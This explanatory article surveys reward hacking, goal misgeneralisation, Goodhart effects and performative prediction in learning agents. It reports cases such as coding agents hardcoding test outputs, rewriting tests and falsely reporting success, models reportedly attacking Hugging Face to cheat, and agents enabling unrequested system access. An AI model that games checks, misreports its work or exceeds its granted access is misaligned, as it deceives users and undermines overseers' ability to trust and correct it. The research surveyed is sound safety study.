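# Unintended behaviour of learning agents in real-world environments

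## What counts as unintended behaviour in an agent that learns

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired from data or reward, rather than by rules someone wrote by hand. Examples include driverless cars, recommender systems, some pricing programs and coding assistants built on large language models. Unintended behaviour is roughly anything such an agent does outside what its designers or users meant it to do, though a precise definition is harder to give.

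Many of these agents act in open environments, where the designers neither list in advance nor control the people, systems and events involved. A chess program only has to handle chess positions, but a coding agent has to handle strangers' half-finished code, servers with odd settings, and users who change their minds. In a coding agent, the language model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Each run produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's steps, tool calls and messages. Much of what researchers know about unintended behaviour comes from reading trajectories.

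### Policy, reward and proxy reward

Some parents pay their child for good homework marks. The payment is the reward, and the child's way of choosing an action in each situation (reading the chapter, ringing a friend, going to bed) is a policy. The parents want the child to learn, but they cannot see learning, so they pay for the mark. The mark is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what somebody really wants. The child can earn the money without learning by copying a classmate's answers. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the copying student to introduce its subject, which most writers now call reward hacking, meaning scoring well on the stated objective by a route its designers did not intend.

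In reinforcement learning, developers let an agent act many times, score the results, and adjust the agent's internal numbers (its weights) so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\*(x, y) for the true value of response y in situation x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy used in training. The reward is misspecified whenever r̃ does not preserve r\*'s ranking of the responses. For example, if a pupil is rewarded for correct homework answers, copied answers score higher than an honest attempt with two mistakes, even though the parents would prefer the honest attempt. The proxy for a language model may come from human raters, another model acting as judge, or an automatic checker such as a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. Raters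 can reward an authoritative tone, and a checker that looks only at final answers gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct derivation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which depends on whether raising the proxy can ever lower the true reward.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes the standard historical example. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. They assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went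 the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The learning algorithm had worked well. Few later cases are as clear, because the proxy, the intention and the gap between them are all easy to see here.

### Whose intention?

The boat's behaviour in the lagoon looks wrong only because everyone knows what a boat race is for. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who was merely testing learning algorithms might call the same behaviour a success. They place two surprising solutions on one spectrum. In a block-stacking task, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's underside, but the agent flipped the red block over instead. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which astonished human experts and proved pivotal in the game. Both solutions were novel and scored well. Krakovna and colleagues know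 of no objective way to tell unwanted solutions from welcome ones, and the difference seems to depend entirely on what the designers wanted.

Users often tell a language-model agent what they want in a hurried sentence or two. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define unintended behaviour as a deviation from the user's intentions, and accept that someone has to infer those intentions from the instruction, the context and the norms of the field. In their main example, a user asks for a restricted account on a computer, and the agent switches on password login for the whole machine, which the instruction never forbade. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) turns the inference into a checklist: the user did not explicitly request the outcome, a careful and competent agent could have done the job without it, it violates a normal expectation, and it came about through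 a plausible misreading or an overuse of delegated control. For example, a request may include making a script executable, but generally not making it writable by every user of the machine.

Jones and colleagues count only unsafe acts and exclude execution errors, such as an agent clicking Delete after correctly inferring that the user wanted Save. This definition suits a safety test but is too narrow for ordinary use, because harmless verbal tics and simple mistakes are also unintended.

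People also disagree about what a good agent should do. *Propensity Inference* (2026) describes a test of whether a model will report its parent company's apparent espionage to someone claiming to be from the US Department of Justice. The test counts reporting as unsanctioned, though the paper acknowledges that a well-meaning model might report it. A claim that behaviour is unintended therefore needs to state what was intended and by whom, because the developer and the user may want different things.

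### Four ways an agent adapts

An agent is adaptive if its behaviour changes with experience. The change can happen in four places.

**Training** changes the weights before release. This is the pupil learning over a school year what earns money.

**Context** is the text a model has in front of it during one session, and a model's behaviour can change within a session while its weights stay fixed. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), language models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with the earlier games still in context and the solution hidden in a file they could open. Two of the five models never opened the file in this set-up. The other three often needed several games to discover it, and a model that had used it once almost certainly used it again. Coding models that revise their work in response to faulty tests can also develop reward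 hacking within a session, without any update to their weights (*COBALT*, 2026).

**Stored memory** carries experience from one session to the next when a scaffold saves notes or old trajectories and feeds them back to the model. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes a customer-service agent whose records link refunds with good ratings, and which starts to offer refunds nobody asked for. Agents can also save tools they have written or rearrange their own working procedure, and these changes, like memory, persist outside the weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) counts both tools and working procedure among the parts of an agent that may change.

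**Retraining on live use** changes a model's weights again after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and ships a new version as often as every five hours.

Knowing where an unintended behaviour is stored helps in fixing it. Starting a fresh session clears the context, and deleting the saved notes clears the memory, but neither removes a habit stored in the weights.

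### Four causes that look alike

Suppose a coding agent reports that the program a developer asked for is finished and working, but the program fails the first time anyone uses it. The false report could result from reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation, distribution shift or plain error.

The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two behaviours that go by that name. The first is exploiting a flawed training reward, which an observer can diagnose only by knowing what the training rewarded. The second is cheating on a task set out in the prompt, such as by rewriting the tests, which an observer can see in a single trajectory whatever its origin. The two often coincide, but a model can learn flattery from a flawed reward without cheating on any task, or cheat on a task without having learned to from a flawed reward.

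Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the agent keep its skills in the new setting, that it be capable of the intended task there, and that its behaviour fit some other goal. The agent need not represent this goal internally or "desire" it. In one example, the researchers showed a language model ten worked dialogues in which it had to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, asking the user for each value. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. This behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering. In an earlier example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of every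 level of a video game. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent trained on and those it meets in use. Goal misgeneralisation usually appears only under such a shift, so the two explanations are compatible. Shift becomes the main explanation when the agent loses competence and shows no sign of pursuing a substitute goal. When Shah and colleagues flipped one agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Jackson and colleagues think the user is the hardest part of the real world to reproduce when training coding agents. An agent can also cause the shift itself. In another of Shah's experiments, agents trained on 25-step games learned to gather shields against monsters. In 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields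 at the expense of the apples that earned the reward. Training on 100-step games, which included stretches without monsters, fixed this.

The remaining category is plain error, in which an agent pursues the right goal under familiar conditions but gets the wrong result. Such errors are common. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long software tasks, sorted 526 failures attributable to the agents. Code that did not work and runs that exceeded the time limit made up 73 percent, and reward hacking made up 15.4 percent. The mix varied greatly, however, and for one pairing of model and scaffold, 24 of 42 failures were reward hacking.

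Not all writers separate these causes. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and related terms for reward hacking, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a flawed objective and a bad generalisation can occur together. The distinction still matters in practice. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a better model of the world helps an agent that is merely incompetent in new conditions, but an agent with the wrong goal may use it to pursue that goal more effectively.

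### Telling the causes apart in the failing program

A cheap first step is to run the same task again, many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split an agent's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part that recurs on every run, and variance is the part that scatters. They call variance divided by total error the error-incoherence, which runs from 0 (the same mistake every time) to 1 (no consistent mistake at all). For coding tasks they record which unit tests each attempt passes. Imagine ten tests and two agents, each of which fails exactly one test per run. If the first agent always fails the same test, its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. If the second fails a different test at random each time, any given test fails with probability 0.1, which gives a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, and so an incoherence of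 0.9. The average scores are identical. (This is one reason to separate average success from reliability, meaning how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent performs.)

Scattered failures suggest plain error and consistent failures suggest a wrong objective, but consistency does not prove one. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the investigators renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The misleading names had caused the mistake, so a wrong objective is not needed to explain it.

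A table of the expected test answers in the agent's program is strong evidence of reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) reports a supposed C compiler that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored outputs. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. A gap between visible and hidden test results is not enough by itself to show reward hacking. In the same study, an agent built a database whose features each worked alone but failed in combination, and the paper does not count that as deliberate hacking.

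The agent's own text in the trajectory may also show that it recognised the shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 runs that two automated judges had both labelled as reward hacking. In 59.3 percent the agent identified a specific shortcut or questioned the method's validity, and in 42.7 percent it identified the shortcut and presented it as a success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models which cheated on its tasks would disavow such strategies when asked. A misunderstanding of the task would not produce that pattern. However, a lack of recognition in the text does not rule out reward hacking, since about four in ten of the *BAITBENCH* runs contained none, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be the reasoning that drove it.

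Goal misgeneralisation would produce different evidence. Suppose that every training task came with thorough tests, so that "make the tests pass" and "make the program work" always earned the same reward. The developer's project has only a token test, and the agent passes it with a broken program and reports success. Three findings would support this reading: the agent does honest work wherever the tests are thorough, it can check the program directly when told to, and training never rewarded a broken program. Outsiders can observe the first two, but the third is in the records of whoever trained the agent. Without it, an outsider often cannot distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a habit that a flawed reward taught.

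An investigator can test for simple distribution shift by changing only the conditions. If the false report appears with an unfamiliar build tool but not with a familiar one, and the agent misread many error messages along the way, it probably could not handle the unfamiliar tool. Karvonen and colleagues use this method, making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt per investigation and generating new responses after each. They trust the measured effect of an edit but do not treat the written explanation based on it as ground truth.

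### Quirks and emergent behaviour

A quirk is a stable habit that is peculiar to one model or model family and serves no purpose. Karvonen and colleagues found that a model replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB. It did the same in other MATLAB requests but never in R or JavaScript. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces another quirk, the growing use of goblin metaphors, to a reward meant for one optional personality.

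Before calling a behaviour a quirk, one has to rule out chance and habits that all models share. *Machine individuality* (2026) does this for models' ratings of words by statistically separating what the models agree on, each model's general leaning, random noise, and a remainder specific to a particular model and word. That remainder forms a coherent pattern, or fingerprint, for each model. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) reviews evidence that a classifier can identify which model wrote an ordinary text from such fingerprints.

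Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody specified and that arises from training or from interaction among agents and their surroundings. The term applies to both the unrequested refunds and Move 37, so it doesn't imply that a behaviour is good or bad. Calling a behaviour a "quirk" or "emergent" also doesn't explain its cause. Both terms apply to the goblins, for example, which were produced by a reward.

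### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory shows what is possible. A proof can establish that a proxy of a certain form can diverge from the true reward, but not how often real agents exploit the difference. Controlled tests show causes because the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest constant, as with the renamed parameters. Their weakness is that people built the situation, sometimes with an incentive to misbehave built in. Logs of ordinary use show how often a behaviour occurs, provided that the sample is representative and that whoever labels the sessions can tell a false report from an honest mistake.

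A single incident is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recounts how OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set. The rate of such attacks is unknown, because nobody has counted the comparable runs in which nothing happened.

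## Theory: what happens when an imperfect reward is maximised

Theorists usually model the true reward and the proxy as two functions, let an optimiser raise the proxy, and work out what happens to the true reward. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, some of which are much more plausible than others.

### Hackable rewards

Suppose a household robot earns proxy points for every mess it removes, while its owners want a clean house and unbroken crockery. The robot has three policies available:

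| Policy | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the house | 8 | 8 |
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 |
| Spill things and clean them up again | 20 | −5 |

The proxy and the true value agree that cleaning beats idling. They disagree about spilling, because a switch from cleaning to spilling raises the proxy by 12 and lowers the true value by 13. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable when such a switch exists. Write J₁(π) for the average total that policy π earns under one reward, and J₂(π) for its average total under the other. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

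J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If the robot could not spill anything, it could only clean or idle, and the same two rewards would be unhackable. Whether a proxy is safe therefore depends on which policies the agent might adopt.

Two rewards are trivially unhackable if one of them gives every policy the same score, or if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. In either case, no change of policy can raise one reward and lower the other. The main theorem is that these are the only unhackable pairs when the set of policies includes all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities. The theorem holds for every environment with finitely many states and actions.

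A second robot from the same paper helps show why randomness matters. Its owners value three clean rooms equally, but the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, it has eight policies, and no switch between them raises the proxy score while lowering the true value. If it can also clean a room with some probability, such a switch exists. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom 90% of the time has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9, while cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

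The general reason is geometric. A policy's expected score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of those frequencies. Unless the imperfect reward and the intended one have the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises the score under one and lowers it under the other. Discarding bad policies doesn't prevent this, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best. It applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies too, since both sets allow small changes in every direction.

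Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the proof had left implicit, which is that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. The same paper considers an agent that has the right reward but plans with an imperfect model of the world, and so may choose the worse of two plans because it misjudges their outcomes. In this case, even for a finite set of policies, there is in general no guarantee that a useful, imperfect model exists that never leads the agent to choose the worse plan.

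### Does training search all those policies?

In practice, though, no training run considers every stochastic policy. A run starts from one network and passes through a limited sequence of versions, and if none of them ever spills anything, the theoretical possibility does no harm. Skalse and colleagues accept much of this objection, writing that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value. They give the example of an agent that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, a policy that training would almost certainly never discover.

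The reply is right about what we can predict from the theorem. The theorem implies that nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable, but in an earlier set of experiments that Skalse and colleagues review, optimising hand-made proxies led to actual hacking in five of nine settings. We can't use that figure to estimate how often hacking happens in ordinary training, because the experimenters built those proxies to study the problem.

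The reply is weaker as reassurance, though, because the result for finite sets guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists. To identify it, a designer would need to know in advance which policies training will visit. Better training also reaches more policies. In CoastRunners, an agent that could not time its passes would have gained little from the lagoon. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running animal that, under improved optimisation, began to cartwheel and moved so well that it broke the simulator. A proxy that was harmless for one generation of agents may therefore fail for the next, even if nobody changes it.

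### Goodhart effects in numbers

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. How badly the measure fails depends on how its errors are distributed.

In a simple model, the true values of a large pool of candidate answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy score adds an independent error with the same distribution. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of an answer's score. An answer that scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 8 has an expected true value of 4. Selecting higher scores still raises the expected true value, though only by half as much as the score.

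Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow value and error to be correlated. If the true value has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, the expected true value at a high proxy score m is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 again gives a factor of one half. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this kind of case benign because, among the top-scoring answers, average value keeps rising even as the correlation between score and value falls towards zero. Their result assumes that true value varies more than error does. Without that assumption, a higher score can imply a lower expected value. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, worse answers tend to get larger errors in their favour, as might happen when a rater is easily impressed by answers that are confident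 but wrong. The factor becomes −0.25, so a score of 4 implies an expected true value of −1.

The shape of the error's tail also matters. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the error is heavy-tailed, mild selection can raise the average true value, while strong selection picks mostly answers with large errors. For example, if the true values are still normal but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, an error above 20 occurs once in 8,000 answers, while a true value above 20 practically never occurs. Answers that score above 4 then have an average true value of about 1.1, but the average falls to about 0.15 for scores above 20 and 0.03 for scores above 100.

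*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general version. If the error is independent and heavy-tailed, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the expected true value under extreme selection returns to the average of the unselected pool. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes this weak form, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form by concentrating large errors on nearly worthless answers, so that maximising the proxy drives the true value to its minimum.

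In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model on the reward model's score, usually minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. Using the 1/x³ tail again, suppose the model learns to give answers with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred. This adds at least 10 to its average score, at a divergence of about 0.15. Giving answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times also adds at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The average proxy reward can therefore increase without limit while the model's distribution of answers stays almost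 identical to the original.

Training may not find such policies, even though they exist. Kwa and colleagues think both the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow. They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. By their theorem, such errors should be harmless if they are independent of true value. Yet earlier experiments had found that true performance declined when training optimised too strongly for the scores of small reward models.

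Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that error and value depend on each other, and a little dependence can be enough. Suppose the proxy scores every answer exactly, except those with true values between −1 and 1, where it adds normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but extreme scores can come only from answers in that range, so the expected true value tends to 0 as selection gets stronger. The reassuring theorems rely mainly on independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice.

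Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but doesn't prevent hacking. A program that stores the expected outputs can still score the maximum 100 percent on a test suite. A cap can also create a new problem, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a trading agent that has no incentive to take huge losses into account because its rewards are clipped.

If true reward first rises and then falls, developers could stop training at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, as optimisation steadily increases along a broad class of paths, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. But finding the turning point requires some measurement of the true reward, which the designers lacked in the first place. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule that stops training before any decline can begin.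 The rule prevented Goodhart effects in every simulated case, but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

### What the proxy leaves out

Proxies can contain random error, but they also often omit something the designers care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities. Limited attention forces trade-offs between them, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure.

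Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100 and the total value is 16. As the optimiser shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20 when all four stand at 5, and anyone who checked at that point would conclude that the proxy worked. But the proxy measures only revenue and engagement, so the optimiser continues until those two reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to 0. The total is then about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

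Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the stronger result that, under two conditions, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually causes an arbitrarily large loss. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which typically holds when gains diminish and costs rise. Second, at least one quantity that the proxy omits must be able to fall very low. In the worked example, diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0, so the damage is limited. Omitting a quantity that the agent cannot affect causes no damage.

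The model has two possible remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every omitted quantity constant, so that gains on the proxy become real gains, but this is hard when nobody has listed those quantities. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy so that it covers whatever currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this produces steady improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. Without the assumption about waste, the strategy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch the agent off immediately.

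Adding a term to the reward can be as harmful as omitting one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment in which an agent passes through a useful intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being in the intermediate state, the agent can get a higher average reward by staying there forever.

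Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a standard result from the economics of employment, that workers neglect the parts of a job their employer doesn't measure. In their model, the quality of a piece of work has N dimensions, the evaluation covers K of them, and the agent divides limited effort among all N. A measured dimension has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is the dimension's true importance, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. An unmeasured dimension has an effective weight of only (1 − λ)w.

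For example, suppose a coding agent divides 100 units of effort between passing tests, which the evaluation measures, and writing readable code, which it does not. Both matter equally (w = 1), r is 1, λ is 0.5, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The ideal split is 50 and 50. The agent's effective weights are 1 for tests and 0.5 for readability, so it splits its effort 80 and 20. Total quality falls by only about 5 percent, but effort on readability falls by 60 percent.

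Wang and Huang describe this as reward hacking, which stretches the term, since a coding agent can neglect readability without cheating. The result also depends on effort being limited and on quality requiring separate effort. If the work that makes code pass its tests also tends to make it readable, the agent will neglect readability less.

In their second result, each tool adds at least one thing to check, and so does each pair of tools that can interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 100 tools give 5,050. A team that can run five checks per tool covers 91 percent of the first total and 10 percent of the second. As tools are added, coverage therefore tends to zero unless the number of checks the team can run grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

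In Wang and Huang's model, one overall score for the finished job could cover every interaction at once, because the designers' true objective is itself a single number, a weighted sum of the dimensions. A judge that reported that sum accurately would leave nothing to exploit. This contradicts their claim that a single number contains too little information about all the dimensions. The practical difficulty is building an accurate judge, and the number of dimensions does not determine how hard that is. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model more tools and measuring whether unevaluated quality falls, but they leave the experiment to future work. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would start to degrade the evaluation itself.

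### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it fits behaviour they have already seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires only that the proxy and the true reward be positively correlated across the situations and actions that policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did.

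In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic. The true aim is to cut total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed alone, this correlation disappeared and commuting got worse than under the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood-glucose regulation, and in a language model trained on human feedback.

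This definition is less strict than hackability, but what counts as hacking depends on the baseline. Spilling, worth −5, is hacking if the household robot's base policy is cleaning, worth 8, but would be an improvement on a base policy worth −10. The definition also excludes an agent that cheats on some tasks but still does better than the baseline overall, though its users might well object.

Using this definition, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, provided that training subtracts a large enough penalty for departing from the base policy. A stronger correlation permits a smaller penalty. Their penalty compares how often the trained and base policies reach each situation and take each action there, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only the choice of action. One different turn at a junction, for example, is a small change in action but can lead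 to a different town. The result formalises the reply that training searches only some policies, with the penalty limiting the search.

However, the size of the penalty depends on a correlation with the true reward, which nobody can write down. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training against every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so that the agent cannot rely on the flaws of a particular one, but someone must still decide how much correlation is sufficient.

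### Predictions that change their target

In the Goodhart calculations, selecting an answer doesn't change how good it is. Recommender systems differ because what they show people can change what people like.

Suppose a video service shows a user some share of sports videos, and next week's interest in sports is

0.4 + 0.5 × the share shown this week.

Every week the service resets the share of sports it shows to match the user's latest interest. Interest starts at 0.4, so the service shows 40 percent sports. Interest then rises to 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.775 over the following weeks, and the gap between the share shown and the resulting interest halves each week. Both approach 0.8, where the formula returns the share that went in: 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. At that point the prediction is perfect, and the user's interest in sports has doubled. An engineer who watched only the prediction error would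 see it fall every week. The service changes the user's interest without planning to, because each weekly update only corrects the previous week's error.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that results from its own use, so that retraining on that data would return the same model. The share of 0.8 is performatively stable.

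A stable model need not have the lowest possible error. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5), so that a higher forecast makes heads more likely. The stable forecast is 0.75, because the coin then lands heads 75 percent of the time. By Perdomo and colleagues' formula, a forecast of about 0.83 has a lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77 percent of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. A learner that minimised this error while fully accounting for its own influence would therefore publish an inaccurate forecast.

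Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved, and if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the sports example, the coefficient has to be below 1, and it is 0.5. With a coefficient of 1.5, interest would hit its ceiling of 1 within a week. Retraining can also oscillate. Suppose every driver avoids a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least one half, and takes it otherwise. A forecast of 1 empties the road, the retrained forecast of 0 fills it, and the cycle repeats forever.

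These assumptions are demanding. Large neural networks generally lack the required curvature, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that standard convergence results still need the data's sensitivity to be small relative to that curvature. The theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. Users who get bored with sports, or who keep a taste they acquired years ago, violate this assumption. A later survey with a similar title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes extensions to several competing models and to generative models that train on their own output. In the generative case, retraining converges if a small enough share of the new training data comes from earlier models.

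Stability is a property of the predictions, so it does not show whether the user is better off at 0.8 than at 0.4, or would have agreed to the change.

### When changing people improves the score

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distribution shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The change can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. But a recommender scored on accuracy can raise its score either by predicting its users better or by making them more predictable, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to guess.

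Whether a learner exploits this depends on the training procedure as well as the score. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent. For example, a recommender's incentive to make tomorrow's users easier to predict stays hidden if the recommender adjusts only to its immediate error, because that error doesn't reflect how today's choice affects tomorrow's users.

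The researchers tested this with a small game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the agent to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation would show that it had learned to improve its own future conditions. Under ordinary training, the agents almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many populations then learned to cooperate, especially large ones. Each learner still optimised only the current round, but those that happened to cooperate could earn more in later rounds, so population-based training copied them.

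Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed even without such an outer procedure. The researchers had set it to ignore future rewards, yet it cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. An agent that has been cooperating usually acts in the good conditions its earlier cooperation created, so it credits its current action with the benefit of the previous one.

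Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender whose users were programmed to grow more interested in whatever they saw. Population-based training raised the recommender's accuracy faster, and also changed users' interests faster and further. When recommenders with the same accuracy were compared, those trained this way changed interests more only if accuracy exceeded 60 percent, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the opportunity to influence users. The experiment shows that a training procedure can amplify such drift, but measuring the drift in real people would require studies of real recommenders.

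The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners among copies of the environment, so that when one learner improves its surroundings, another gets the benefit. In most settings, this reduced cooperation in the small game to near the ordinary level, but it did not work in the simulated recommender.

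## Controlled tests: how often agents cheat on the stated objective

The early controlled tests used simulated agents that learned a single task from scratch. In one of them, Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment with the relocated coin, the training reward was correct. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead gave agents faulty rewards and varied the agents' capability. In one simulation, a learned driver had to merge from a ramp onto a busy motorway, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the motorway, while one stationary car barely affected the average. As the networks grew, the behaviour changed abruptly and the true reward dropped with it.

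Those agents needed long training in one environment before they went wrong in it. Researchers have since found that language models exploit tasks they were not trained on. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models text versions of games from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small grid puzzles. Some of these puzzles score an agent on a hidden measure of performance as well as on the reward it can see. In one puzzle, a short route crosses a hazardous area, and a supervisor is present only some of the time. All four models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden measure.

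Another puzzle is a miniature boat race that awards points for crossing arrows around a circuit. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off one arrow, much like the boat in the CoastRunners lagoon. It averaged only 9.4 points of visible reward, while a model that completed laps averaged 24.1, so the loop looks more like an error than reward hacking.

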